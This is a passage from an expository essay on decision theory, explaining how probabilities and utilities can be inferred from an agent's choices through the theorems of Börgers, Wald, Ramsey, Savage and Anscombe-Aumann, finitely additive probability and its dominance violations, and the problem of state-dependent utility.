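*Pure Strategy Dominance* (Börgers 1993) takes a different approach that avoids the coin. Suppose an observer knows that the agent prefers 10 to 2 and 2 to 1, but not by how much. The observer may then choose both the prior and the utilities. With an even prior and utilities of 0, 0.9 and 1 for the outcomes 1, 2 and 10, the act (2, 2) is best because its expected utility is 0.9, while the other two acts each have 0.5.

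A toss between the other acts also has an expected utility of 0.5 in each state, so under these utilities it doesn't dominate (2, 2) either. On a scale where the outcome 1 has a utility of 0 and the outcome 10 has a utility of 1, some prior makes (2, 2) best exactly when the outcome 2 has a utility of at least 0.5. Under the original numbers, its utility on this scale was only 1/9.

Guarino (2023), in *Revealing Sequential Rationality and Forward Induction*, restates Börgers's exact condition. An act fits no prior and no utilities that respect the ranking if and only if, on every nonempty set of states, some single act dominates it there. The dominating act can differ from one set to another. For (2, 2), there are three sets to check:

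- On state 1 alone, (10, 1) dominates it.
- On state 2 alone, (1, 10) dominates it.
- On both states together, neither act does.

So (2, 2) passes. Börgers's condition covers every set of states because a prior may assign some states zero probability, and this makes it more permissive than ordinary dominance. For example, when (5, 5) is available, (5, 0) also passes, because the two acts tie in state 1 and an agent certain of that state could choose either.

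If the prior must give every state positive weight, the test becomes simpler. With finitely many states and outcomes, an act fits some such prior and some utilities exactly when no single available act dominates it. If none does, every alternative with a different ranking of results must be worse in at least one state. The observer can make that shortfall outweigh any gains elsewhere by choosing utilities that rise steeply among poor outcomes and flatten among good ones, and by putting far more weight on the states where the chosen act does well.

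Börgers's theorem therefore doesn't need measured utilities or a coin, but the observer learns less from it. Someone who already knows that the agent would take an even chance of 10 or 1 over a certain 2 can't use 0.9 to justify the choice. The theorem also assumes that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes and that an outcome has the same utility in every state. Guarino extends the result to decisions with several stages and suggests that experimenters could use it to test whether people choose rationally, without assuming anything about their attitudes to risk.

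### One policy in one problem

An agent's choice can fit a prior that the agent never used. Suppose an agent multiplies its payoffs in the two states and chooses the act with the highest product. With (10, 1), (1, 10) and (7, 7), the products are 10, 10 and 49, so it chooses (7, 7). Maximising expected payoff with an even prior would lead to the same choice. A reader of Demski's essay raised this objection using the example of Nash bargaining, in which two parties maximise the product of their gains, and Demski largely agreed.

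The implied prior may also change from one problem to the next. Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, shows that someone who follows Wald's approach always chooses as if maximising expected utility, even if their preferences between acts don't fit it. This is true even of minmax, Wald's own cautious rule of picking the policy with the best worst-case expected result.

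Suppose an agent uses this rule in two problems about the same states. Offered (10, 1) and (1, 10), it tosses a fair coin and has an expected utility of 5.5 in either state. This policy is optimal only under a prior that gives state 1 probability 1/2. Offered (10, 1) and (1, 4), it takes (10, 1) with probability 1/4 and has an expected utility of 3.25 in either state. This policy is optimal only under a prior that gives state 1 probability 1/4. Each policy is admissible in its own problem, but no single prior makes both optimal.

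If the agent faces both problems at once and their utilities add up, its two policies give it an expected total of 8.75 in either state. Taking (1, 10) in one problem and (10, 1) in the other would have given it a certain total of 11, so its policies are dominated in the combined problem. The agent would have found the better pair if it had applied the minmax rule to both problems together. The theorem gives an agent a reason to use one prior throughout, but only across decisions that it could plan together.

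The form of the problem also affects what an observer can detect. James Dow and Sérgio da Costa Werlang showed that an investor who dislikes unknown odds may refuse to trade an asset over a wide range of prices, which no expected utility maximiser would do. They assumed that investors know the price when they trade. Greinecker and Kuzmics (2020), in *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*, consider markets with limit orders, which are instructions to trade only if the price reaches a certain level. In these markets, everything such an investor does matches the behaviour of some expected utility maximiser.

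An observer may also see a series of actions without knowing what the agent learned along the way. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (2025) proves that some prior and some information can explain the series unless it is "truly dominated". A series is truly dominated if some rule for replacing the agent's actions as it goes along would make the agent better off in every state when it would have chosen that series, and would never make it worse off when it would have chosen another.

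### The ranking within each state

Thornley objects that the complete class theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences within each state. This is true of Wald's version, because a loss function gives every result a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. If an agent can't compare a teaching job with an office job, the theorem can't represent that (section 8). Börgers's version needs only a ranking, but that ranking must also be complete. Demski's reconstruction still makes the assumption, as part of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

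The April 2026 post *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* similarly objects that the theorem begins with an agent that already has a utility function. It offers a theorem that assumes no preferences. An agent faces a list of lotteries and picks one, perhaps at random. Its behaviour is "consequentialist" if the list alone determines how it chooses. This permits strange agents, including one that always takes the first option on the list.

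The post then describes the agent as a leader appointing a successor, who will face one of several lists with known probabilities. The leader is "reflectively stable" if, whenever some candidate would bring about the same results on each list as the leader would, the leader's choice of successor leads to the same overall lottery as appointing that candidate. A leader who always takes the first option fails this test. Suppose the successor must choose between an apple and a pear, listed in that order. The leader would take the apple, but appoints the first candidate on their own list even if that candidate would take the pear.

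With finitely many outcomes, the theorem states that a consequentialist leader is reflectively stable in all such situations if and only if it maximises expected utility, with further utility functions to break any ties. The theorem doesn't assume a ranking at the outset, but its premise that the list alone fixes the agent's behaviour excludes an agent that settles hard comparisons by its earlier choices. Dominance is not among the premises, and every option comes with stated chances. The proof uses a separating hyperplane, as Wald's theorem does, but the post's points have probabilities rather than utilities as coordinates, so the hyperplane gives utilities rather than probabilities.

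## When neither probabilities nor utilities are given

An observer who knows neither an agent's probabilities nor its utilities has too many unknowns to solve for. In section 2, the agent's indifference between the city for certain and an act that yields the sea if it rains gave only the equation u(city) = w, in which both sides are unknown. Frank Ramsey found a way to solve this problem in his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*. Savage found another, and Anscombe and Aumann found a third, which again uses some stated chances.

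### Ramsey's even event

Ramsey starts by looking for an event that the agent treats as even. Suppose the agent prefers $100 to nothing, and doesn't care for its own sake whether the next number plate to pass ends in an odd or an even digit. Offer it a choice between $100 if the digit is odd and $100 if the digit is even, with nothing otherwise. If it is indifferent, and w and v are its weights on odd and even, then

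w·u($100) + v·u($0) = w·u($0) + v·u($100), so (w − v)(u($100) − u($0)) = 0.

The two utilities differ, so w = v. The observer can work this out without knowing either utility. To conclude that both weights are 1/2, the observer must also assume that they add up to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* points out that Ramsey's definition of probability presupposes this.

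We can now treat the event that the digit is even as a fair coin. We set u($0) = 0 and u($100) = 1, and ask which sure amounts the agent finds as good as various bets on the digit.

| Sure amount | Equally good bet | Utility of the sure amount |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | $100 if odd, nothing if even | 0.5 |
| $18 | $40 if odd, nothing if even | 0.25 |
| $65 | $100 if odd, $40 if even | 0.75 |

More bets of this kind would give the utilities of the amounts in between. The observer can then use the utilities to measure any other probability. If the agent finds $18 for certain as good as a ticket that pays $100 if there is a train strike, its probability p for a strike satisfies p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = 0.25, so p = 0.25. De Finetti's method from section 4 would give a probability of 0.18, which is too low because this agent values its first few dollars more than later ones.

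Ramsey's method requires that the agent not care in itself whether the plate is even, a condition Ramsey called ethical neutrality. If the agent thinks odd numbers are unlucky, "$100 with an odd plate" and "$100 with an even plate" are different outcomes, and swapping the prizes changes more than which event pays. Philosophers have often questioned the condition, and Elliott (2017), in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, offers a representation theorem that does not require it. He also describes Ramsey's own theorem as somewhat incomplete.

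The calculations above assume that the agent multiplies utilities by weights and adds the results. Ramsey's axioms are supposed to describe the preferences for which this works, but he only sketched them. Savage gave a full proof.

### Savage's postulates

Savage's agent ranks acts, and an act can be any function from states to outcomes. This includes acts that nobody could offer, such as one that yields a picnic in the sunshine if it rains. Call an event *null* if changing what an act yields there never affects the agent's preferences. Savage's seven postulates are, in plain words:

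1. **P1.** The agent's preferences between acts are complete and transitive.
2. **P2.** A preference between two acts does not depend on the states in which they give the same outcome. (This is the sure-thing principle.)
3. **P3.** If the agent prefers one outcome to another, it also prefers it given any event that is not null.
4. **P4.** If the agent would rather have a prize depend on event A than on event B, it would also choose A for any other prize.
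5. **P5.** There are two outcomes such that the agent prefers one to the other.
6. **P6.** If the agent prefers act f to act g, then for any outcome x one can divide the states into finitely many events, each so unimportant that changing f or g to yield x there leaves the preference as it was.
7. **P7.** If the agent prefers f to every outcome that g might yield, it finds f at least as good as g. If it prefers every outcome that g might yield to f, it finds g at least as good as f. Both also hold given any event.

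Savage proved from these that there are a probability P and a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The formula for expected utility is the same as in section 2, but the probabilities now come from the agent's preferences.

Only one assignment of probabilities fits the preferences, provided an outcome is worth the same in every state (more on this in section 7). The utility function must be bounded, so no series of outcomes can increase in value without limit.

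### From "more likely" to a number

Savage derives probabilities before utilities. He defines A as more likely than B if the agent would rather have a prize depend on A than on B. For example, an agent that prefers $100 if it rains to $100 if the train is late considers rain more likely. Axiom P4 requires this ranking to be the same for every prize. Without it, the same agent might prefer a car if the train is late to a car if it rains.

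According to *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals* (2013), the first five postulates imply that the agent can compare any two events, that its comparisons are transitive, that no event is less likely than the impossible one, and that adding the same extra states to two events doesn't change which is likelier. These rules don't guarantee that a probability fits the comparisons. The four judgements about the five-horse race in section 4 obey the last rule, but no probability fits them.

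P6 closes the gap because it lets the observer divide the states as finely as necessary. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015), which applies Savage's theorem to physics, suggests roulette wheels with more and more slots, or repeated throws of a die. Coin tosses also work. If someone tosses a coin four times and the agent doesn't mind which of the 16 possible sequences a prize depends on, it treats the sequences as equally likely. Any probability that fits its preferences must then give each sequence 1/16, even though nobody has told the agent that the coin is fair.

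The agent can also compare rain with sets of sequences. If it would rather have the prize depend on rain than on any 5 of the sequences, but would rather have it depend on any 6 of them than on rain, its probability of rain must be between 5/16 and 6/16. With eight tosses there are 256 sequences, and the agent might place the probability of rain between 87/256 and 88/256, or roughly 0.340 and 0.344. Each extra toss halves the gap, and only one number fits every comparison.

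If the person with the odd judgements about the horses also had to compare each horse with sets of coin sequences, the same procedure would give every horse a number. Those numbers would contradict at least one of the four judgements, so the person can't extend their comparisons to the coin without breaking one of Savage's postulates.

Once the observer has probabilities, they can derive utilities almost as in section 2. An act with finitely many outcomes now corresponds to a lottery, and Savage shows that the agent is indifferent between acts that correspond to the same lottery. So an event with an implied probability of 0.7 can replace the 70% chance used to measure the value of a weekend in the city. P7 extends the result to acts with infinitely many outcomes.

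### Calibrating against a wheel

The construction becomes much shorter if the observer can use a roulette wheel that the agent already accepts as fair. Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann took this approach in 1963. They called a gamble with stated chances a roulette lottery and one without them a horse lottery. According to the notes in *A Definition of Subjective Probability by Anscombe and Aumann*, the idea is to find a stated chance that the agent considers equivalent to the uncertain event. The observer offers the agent a choice between $100 if a certain horse wins and $100 with chance q on the wheel. The agent chooses the horse when q is small and the wheel when q is large, and the value of q at which it switches is its probability that the horse will win.

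In the general theorem, an act can yield a lottery in each state. HET Website's *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach* applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms to preferences between such acts. Mixing two acts means mixing the lotteries they yield in each state. On their own, the four axioms give only a sum with one term for each state, as in section 3. A further axiom, that the agent ranks lotteries the same way in every state that matters, separates the weights from the utilities, even when there are only two states.

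Their original version also assumes that the agent doesn't mind whether the wheel spins before or after the race. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two horses the agent's $100 ticket is on. If the toss comes before the race, the agent then holds a ticket on one horse and may have no idea how good that horse is. If the toss comes after the race, the agent has an even chance of $100 whichever horse wins. An agent that dislikes unknown odds may care which comes first (section 8).

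The same idea came up in the 2019 discussion beneath Yudkowsky's essay. Wentworth had objected that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies only where the probabilities are objective, as in a casino. Another reader replied that some source of accepted chances is enough, because one can compare everything else with it. In the reader's example, which works like the spinner in section 1, an agent prefers A to B. If the agent finds a 60% chance of A (with B otherwise) as good as an act that yields A if X happens and B if it doesn't, then it gives X a probability of 0.6.

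Wentworth found this useful, but gave two reasons for thinking that it didn't settle the matter. One was that an agent may not have the internal structure the reply assumes. He took the reply to describe an agent with one part that estimates probabilities and another that uses them to maximise expected utility. A trader could then design bets to which the first part assigns whatever probability the trader wants. But the theorems show only that an agent acts *as if* it had these parts. Wentworth's example of a system without a neat division was a Kalman filter, which keeps revising an estimate, such as an aircraft's position, as noisy measurements come in. He argued that if the two parts can't be separated, nobody can construct lotteries with specified probabilities for the second one.

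This doesn't seem to be a problem for Anscombe and Aumann's method, because an observer can offer bets on the wheel and record the agent's choices without looking inside the agent. The method does require the agent to treat equal sectors of the wheel alike. To check this, the observer can put the same prize on each of 100 equal sectors in turn and see whether the agent is ever willing to pay for a particular one. If it isn't, the observer can infer the 1% for each sector from choices instead of assuming it, and the wheel serves the same purpose as Savage's coin. If the agent does have a favourite sector, its indifference shows only that it considers X as likely as some part of the wheel, and that part may not have a probability of 0.6.

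Wentworth's other, stronger reason is that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't explain why probabilities should matter to an agent at all. The reply shows how to carry probabilities over from the wheel to everything else, but it assumes the agent already weighs outcomes by the chances on the wheel. Savage's postulates don't assume this, so the question is what supports them.

### What avoiding dominance supports

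P1 requires preferences to be both transitive and complete, and the arguments for the two requirements are quite different. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a trader can charge it a penny each time to swap A for C, C for B and B for A, which leaves it with A again and three cents poorer. This is an argument for transitivity, or at least against cycles. An agent that can't compare two options doesn't have to make any of these swaps, so completeness needs a separate argument. *A summary of Savage's foundations for probability* argues that without completeness there would be two kinds of indifference. A reader of that summary saw nothing wrong with having two, and pointed to John Conway's mathematical theory of games, in which games are only partially ordered.

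P2 has the switch argument from section 3, along with that argument's assumptions about how an agent chooses over time.

P3 is the postulate closest to dominance. *On rereading Savage* (2021) reports Savage's theorem that, given P1 and P2, P3 is equivalent to admissibility, the principle that also underlies Wald's work. But we must rank the outcomes before we can say that one act dominates another. Suppose an agent prefers an umbrella to sunglasses when it rains and sunglasses to an umbrella when it doesn't, and on balance would rather be given the umbrella. This agent violates P3. If we go by its overall ranking, "an umbrella if it rains, sunglasses if not" is dominated by "an umbrella either way", which is absurd. In Savage's framework, we would instead describe the outcomes as "staying dry" and "seeing comfortably". So an appeal to dominance supports P3 only after we have described the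 outcomes so that their ranking is the same in every state.

Avoiding dominance doesn't support P4. Consider an agent that values an act by adding up these numbers:

| Payoff | Value if it rains | Value if it is dry |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| $10 | 6 | 5 |
| $100 | 20 | 30 |

Perhaps $10 pays for a taxi in the rain, while $100 pays for a boat trip on a dry day. This agent would rather win $10 if it rains than if it's dry, but would rather win $100 if it's dry. These preferences violate P4, and Savage's definition of "more likely" implies that rain is more likely when the prize is $10 and less likely when it is $100. Yet a trader can't exploit this agent. It never chooses a dominated plan, because a plan that pays at least as much in both states and more in one always has a higher total. It also has no reason to abandon its plans later, since the value of a payoff in one state doesn't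 depend on what the agent would have received in the other.

P5 excludes only an agent that finds every outcome equally good. For such an agent, no act is better than any other, so none is dominated. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof* notes that any probability would represent this agent's preferences.

P6 is there mainly to make the construction work. *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals* points out that it presupposes infinitely many states, and the economist Franz Dietrich adds that Savage's axioms allow as few as two outcomes. Suppose there are only two states, rain and no rain, and an agent gives rain a probability of 0.6 and maximises expected dollars. It prefers $10 if it rains to $8 if it rains. If P6 held, we could divide the states into events so small that changing the second act to pay $1,000 on any one of them would leave the preference unchanged. But no event here is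 smaller than a single state, and paying $1,000 on either state reverses the preference. So the agent violates P6 even though it maximises expected utility.

If the agent treats a coin as one would expect, the observer can usually satisfy P6 by adding a coin to the description and tossing it repeatedly. But P6 also rules out an agent that won't accept any risk of a terrible outcome, however small, because for that agent no event is small enough to ignore. Like continuity in section 3, this part of P6 doesn't follow from avoiding losses.

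P7 looks like dominance, and some authors call it that. Baccelli and Hartmann note that Savage used the informal sure-thing principle to motivate it too, and that it has a distinctive effect only for acts with infinitely many outcomes. But P7 compares one act with each separate outcome of the other, rather than comparing the two acts state by state, and it never requires a strict preference. The postulates therefore allow an agent to ignore an improvement when acts have infinitely many outcomes.

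### Better in every state, yet no better

The April 2026 post mentioned in section 1 is by Shuo Li, who proved the results with Jingni Yang. Suppose the states form an endless list, every set of states counts as an event, and the outcomes are amounts of money. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* states that preferences satisfying Savage's postulates then always violate strict dominance. An agent with such preferences is indifferent between some pair of acts even though one pays more than the other in every state.

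The first step is to show that each individual state has probability zero. This holds because Savage's postulates imply that any event with positive probability splits into two equally likely parts, and a single state cannot be split.

It follows that any finite set of states also has probability zero, although all the states together have probability 1. Such a probability is *finitely additive*, which means that the probability that one of finitely many non-overlapping events happens is the sum of their probabilities. It isn't *countably additive*, which would require the same for an endless list of events, because the zero probabilities of the states add up to zero rather than 1. The agent in section 4 that thinks every whole number equally likely has a probability of this kind. *Countably Additive Subjective Probabilities* (Stinchcombe, 1997) calculates that it is 1/2 for the even numbers,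 1/7 for the multiples of seven and zero for the powers of two.

Now compare an act that pays 1/n dollars in state n with one that always pays nothing.

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 100 | State n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 1/n dollars | $1 | $0.50 | $0.33 | $0.01 | 1/n dollars |
| Pay nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first act pays more than a cent only in states 1 to 99, which have a combined probability of zero, so its expected utility is no higher than the utility of one cent. By the same reasoning, it is no higher than the utility of any smaller positive amount. Unless utility jumps as soon as the agent has any money, the first act's expected utility equals the utility of nothing. The agent is therefore indifferent between the two acts, even though the first pays more in every state.

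If there is such a jump, one can add the same fixed amount to the payoffs of both acts. A utility function that always rises with money can jump at only countably many amounts, so there is always another amount at which the argument works.

The example is much older than the post. *Savage's Axioms Usually Imply Violation of Strict Stochastic Dominance* (Wakker, 1993) described an agent that satisfies all of Savage's axioms but is willing to exchange an act for one that is certain to turn out worse. Stinchcombe reports that Wakker's acts yield 1/n and 1/(n + 1), and traces similar examples to Ernest Adams in 1962 and to Seidenfeld and Schervish in 1983.

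Li claims to go further than these examples by proving that the failure affects every probability that Savage's theorem can produce. For an infinite list of states, this adds little. Stinchcombe had already noted in a footnote that his example works for any finitely additive probability that one can keep dividing, because all of them give finite sets probability zero.

The more substantial part concerns states too numerous to list, such as the points on a line. The proof needs an event with positive probability that divides into an endless list of pieces, each with probability zero, so that an act can yield an extra 1/n on the nth piece. To show that such an event always exists, it uses the *axiom of constructibility*, which roughly limits mathematics to sets built up in stages from simpler ones. The usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute this axiom. Here it rules out certain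 exotic sets on which a countably additive probability could assign a value to every subset. Someone who doesn't accept the axiom can still accept the result for a list of states without accepting it for a line.

### How much does the agent lose?

Stinchcombe calls this "not very much dominance". For any positive amount, the agent is certain that the better act will beat the other by less. It might give up the better act for free, but it would not pay any fixed sum to get the worse one. It also never strictly prefers a dominated act, and Wakker confirms that it always strictly prefers the better act if the acts have only finitely many outcomes.

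Li writes in the post that the result isn't a money pump, and that exploiting the indifference would take further assumptions about trade. Elsewhere Li claims that there is a simple Dutch book against Savage's agents. Wakker had already said the same of his own example.

Finite additivity has worse consequences, such as Adams's example of a sure loss of fixed size. Suppose a number will come up, and the agent gives 1 a probability of 1/4, 2 a probability of 1/8, 3 a probability of 1/16 and so on. These probabilities add up to only 1/2, although some number is certain to come up. Someone offers the agent 25 cents now in return for paying 80 cents if the number is 1, which has an expected gain of 5 cents. They also offer it 12.5 cents in return for paying 80 cents if the number is 2, and so on. Each bet has a positive expected gain, but if the agent takes them all, it collects 50 cents and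 pays out 80, whichever number comes up. This requires infinitely many bets, which was a reason in section 4 for not worrying about a similar case.

Seidenfeld and Schervish found a kind of loss that needs far fewer trades. Here is a simple case. Someone tosses a fair coin and then picks a whole number. After heads, the number is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on. After tails, every number is equally likely, so each has probability zero. (Each combination of a coin result and a number can be an event with many states in it, so that one can keep dividing it as Savage requires.)

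An agent that values every dollar equally will pay 49 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the coin landed tails. Then it hears the number, say 7. That number had a positive probability after heads and zero probability after tails, so the agent becomes certain of heads and sells the ticket for a cent. The same happens with any other number, so the agent loses 48 cents in every state over the two trades. An agent that looked ahead wouldn't buy the ticket, but that means turning down a bet it considers favourable, as the sophisticated agents in section 3 sometimes must.

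### Which assumption to give up

The usual repair is to require countable additivity and let only some sets of states count as events. Suppose act f is better than act g on an event with probability 0.2 and no worse anywhere else. Consider the set of states where f is better by at least 1 unit of utility, then the set where it is better by at least 1/2, then 1/3, and so on. Together, these growing sets cover the whole event, so by countable additivity their probabilities approach 0.2, and one of them must have a probability of at least 0.1. If it is the set for 1/50, f's expected utility is at least 0.1 × 1/50 = 0.002 higher than g's, and the agent prefers f. An improvement confined to an event with probability zero, like the dart hitting the exact midpoint in section 2, still makes no difference.

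In 1964 the mathematician Cesáreo Villegas gave axioms for comparing events that lead to countably additive probabilities. Li accepts that the 2026 result doesn't apply to this approach, but objects that the agent no longer ranks every act. Li thinks an artificial general intelligence, being general, should be able to evaluate them all.

This restriction seems minor. Stinchcombe points out that it doesn't limit what an act can do in any particular state, because changing a permitted act in one state gives another permitted act. The excluded acts depend on sets so irregular that mathematicians need the axiom of choice to prove they exist, and it is hard to imagine a trader offering a bet on one. Savage indicated that his theory didn't need every set of states to be an event. However, under this repair the states can't just form an endless list if each state is an event, since the probabilities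 would again be an endless list of zeros. The agent needs a richer set of states, such as the possible positions of a spinner.

Stinchcombe prefers to add states. In the example with payments of 1/n, one can add ideal states that lie beyond every whole number and move all the probability onto them. The payment shrinks to zero as n grows, so both acts pay nothing in the new states. The first act is now better only in states with a total probability of zero, so the agent's indifference is no longer surprising. Adding states also removes the two money pumps, whose original descriptions left out states with positive probability. The agent's choices hardly change, but one has to believe in the extra states, and Stinchcombe concedes that the new spaces can have peculiar mathematical properties.

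*Savage Without Monotonicity*, an abstract for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, lists other ways to block the construction, including limits on the outcomes, the acts or the states. Limiting the outcomes is probably the easiest to accept. If money comes only in whole cents up to some maximum, the agent can't receive 1/n dollars in every state, and any improvement is worth at least the smallest difference in utility between two amounts. The abstract also mentions adding dominance as an axiom. That can't mean adding it to all seven postulates when there is an infinite list of states and the outcomes are money, since the result is that dominance conflicts with the postulates there.

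Whether a rational agent's probabilities must be countably additive remains in dispute. Liu (2020), in *Countable Additivity, Idealisation, and Conceptual Realism*, argues that Savage's reason for leaving it out is inconclusive. One could use the ticket on tails to argue for requiring it, but the trader's plan works only if the agent might hear any of infinitely many reports. Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020) observe that Savage's theorem requires giving up countable additivity, while Kenneth Arrow's later version requires accepting it. Their own theorem requires only finite additivity and is compatible with either view.

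## Checking whether the implied probabilities are the agent's own

In section 3, one agent's choices fitted both a 60% and a 50% chance of rain, depending on how much money was worth to it in the rain. Savage's method doesn't remove this ambiguity. Suppose it gives an agent weights of 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for dry weather, with a utility function u. For any act that yields x if it rains and y if it is dry,

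0.6u(x) + 0.4u(y) = 0.5 × 1.2u(x) + 0.5 × 0.8u(y).

The right-hand side gives the two kinds of weather equal probabilities and rescales the utilities to compensate. Baccelli (2019) gives the general method in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*. We can replace the probabilities p(s) with any others q(s), as long as both are positive in every state, if we multiply the utilities in state s by p(s)/q(s).

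Savage's postulates only concern choices, so they can't distinguish the two descriptions. The agent in section 6 who wanted a taxi in the rain and a boat trip in the sun violated P4, because the relative value of $10 and $100 differed between the states. Here that relative value is the same in both states, and only the overall scale differs.

Comparing bets with a roulette wheel doesn't reveal the agent's own probabilities either. Let u be 0 for nothing and 1 for $100, and suppose the agent considers rain 50% likely, with utilities of 1.2u if it rains and 0.8u otherwise. A ticket for $100 if it rains is worth 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 to it. A chance q of $100 on the wheel is worth q × (0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = q, since the wheel can pay out whether or not it rains. The agent therefore switches from the ticket to the wheel at q = 0.6, and the observer infers a 60% probability of rain, though the agent's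 is 50%. Ramsey's number plates have the same weakness. An agent that is indifferent about which digit pays could give "odd" a probability of 1/3, if prizes are worth twice as much to it when the digit is odd.

### Rescaling one state

With the acts (10, 1), (1, 10) and (7, 7) from section 5, choosing (7, 7) implied a probability between 1/3 and 2/3 for state 1. Now suppose everything is worth twice as much in state 1 as the observer thought. The acts become (20, 1), (2, 10) and (14, 7), and the agent's choice is best when

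- 14p + 7(1 − p) ≥ 20p + (1 − p), so p ≤ 0.5, and
- 14p + 7(1 − p) ≥ 2p + 10(1 − p), so p ≥ 0.2.

The agent's behavior hasn't changed, but the implied range has moved to 0.2–0.5. Doubling the utilities in a state halves the odds that the observer infers for it. Multiplying them by 100 would put p between about 0.005 and 0.02.

We can't tell which scale is right from the fact that an agent avoids dominance. Doubling the payoffs in state 1 never changes which of two acts does better there, so the same acts are dominated before and after. This is also true of Wald's dominance between policies, because each policy's expected utility in state 1 doubles too. State-independent utility therefore needs a separate defence, as P4 did in section 6.

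### Mr Smith's bets

The economist Robert Aumann raised the problem in a letter to Savage, with a case that Baccelli (2017), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, works out in detail. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. He is a surgeon, and she wants to know what he thinks of her chances. A decision theorist tries to find out by offering him bets. Mr Smith maximises expected utility, and $x is worth x units to him if she lives. Her death might change him in several ways:

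| If she dies, he becomes | Utility of $x if she dies | His probability of her death | Probability suggested by his bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | √x | 1/2 | Depends on the prize |
| Ascetic | −x | 1/3 | Below that of an impossible event |
| Devastated | The same for every x | 1/2 | 0 |
| Downhearted | x/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The cautious husband violates P4. He can bet on his wife's death or on some 10% event that can occur only if she lives. For a prize of $100, the bet on her death is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5 and the bet on the 10% event is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he prefers the bet on the 10% event. For a prize of $9, the values are 1.5 and 0.9, so he prefers the bet on her death. The ascetic husband violates P3, because he would rather not have the money if she dies.

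In those two cases the observer can at least tell that something is wrong. But the devastated and downhearted husbands satisfy all of Savage's postulates, so the observer gets a precise but wrong probability. The downhearted husband values a dollar on his wife's recovery at 0.5 and a dollar on her death at 0.25, so the observer would infer from his bets that he thinks recovery is twice as likely as death. Baccelli concludes that only one inference from bets is safe. If changing the payoffs in some event would ever affect the agent's preferences, the agent gives that event a positive probability.

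If we described the outcomes more fully, so that Mr Smith wins "$100 as a widower" instead of "$100", the observer would have to ask about acts that make him a widower while his wife is alive, because in Savage's framework any outcome can occur in any state.

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane argued in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) that the implied probabilities depend on which payoffs the observer treats as constant. In a simple version of their currency example, a pound will be worth $1 if the Left wins an election and $2 if the Right wins. An agent that values every extra dollar equally within each state is indifferent between $100 if the Left wins and $100 if the Right wins. An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same in both states infers even odds. The agent is also indifferent between £100 if the Left wins and £50 if the Right wins. An observer who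 assumes that a pound is worth the same in both states infers that 100p = 50(1 − p), where p is the probability that the Left wins, so p is only 1/3.

The agent's bets satisfy Savage's postulates in either currency. The two assumptions can't both be true, but we can't tell from the agent's choices which one is false, or whether both are. Baccelli (2019) sums up the difficulty by saying that choices identify the probability and the utility only as a pair.

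How much this matters depends on what the observer wants. Any of the matching pairs will predict Mr Smith's own bets. But Mrs Smith has to decide whether to have the operation, and a probability that combines her husband's medical opinion with his expected grief is no use to her.

### Observing more than choices between acts

In 1961 the economist Jacques Drèze proposed looking at agents who can influence which state occurs. Suppose a tennis player wins a match with probability 0.8 if she plays properly and 0.4 if she plays carelessly, and she cares only about money, not about how she plays. With u($0) = 0 and u($100) = 1, a ticket that pays $100 if she wins is worth 0.8 to her, because she would then play properly. A ticket that pays $100 if she loses is worth 0.6, because she would then play carelessly.

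Now try to rescale the utilities as before, multiplying them by a if she wins and by b if she loses, and dividing her probabilities by the same numbers. The new probabilities have to add up to 1 for both ways of playing, so

0.8/a + 0.2/b = 1 and 0.4/a + 0.6/b = 1.

The only solution is a = b = 1. If an agent can't influence the weather and has weights of 0.6 and 0.4, there is only one equation, 0.6/a + 0.4/b = 1. It has many solutions, including the 1.2 and 0.8 from the start of this section. Baccelli proves that the method works in general if the agent's possible probability assignments include as many linearly independent ones as there are states. (Linearly independent means that none of them is a weighted combination of the others.)

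The proof assumes that influencing the outcome has no downside for the agent, or at least the same downside whichever way it acts. It also assumes that the value of an outcome in a given state doesn't depend on which act produced it. Even then, the observer has to know that the player can influence the match. A spectator who can't influence it might think the probability of a win could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8 and evaluate each ticket by the most favourable figure. That spectator would also value the tickets at 0.8 and 0.6. Baccelli points out that Drèze's model is behaviourally indistinguishable from this kind of optimism.

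The same algebra can therefore identify the beliefs of some agents that use several probabilities at once, even if they have no influence over events (section 8). It can't identify the beliefs of an ordinary expected utility maximiser without such influence, such as Mr Smith if another surgeon operates.

Edi Karni and David Schmeidler instead add hypothetical questions. In a simplified version of their method, the observer asks the downhearted Mr Smith to suppose that the operation has an even chance of success. He says that a bet paying $100 if his wife recovers would then be as good as one paying $200 if she dies, so a dollar is worth half as much to him if she dies. When he actually bets, he finds $100 if she recovers as good as $800 if she dies. If p is his probability that she recovers, then 100p = 0.5 × 800(1 − p), which gives p = 0.8. An observer who had assumed that money was worth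 the same to him either way would have calculated p as 8/9.

Nobody can make Mr Smith bet on a supposition that he knows to be false, so the method relies on what he says he would do. Baccelli (2017) argues that any complete solution must also go beyond choices in some way. The hypothetical question has an advantage over simply asking Mr Smith how likely his wife is to recover, because he needs to know only his own values to answer it, and his real bets then determine the probability.

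### Prices in a market

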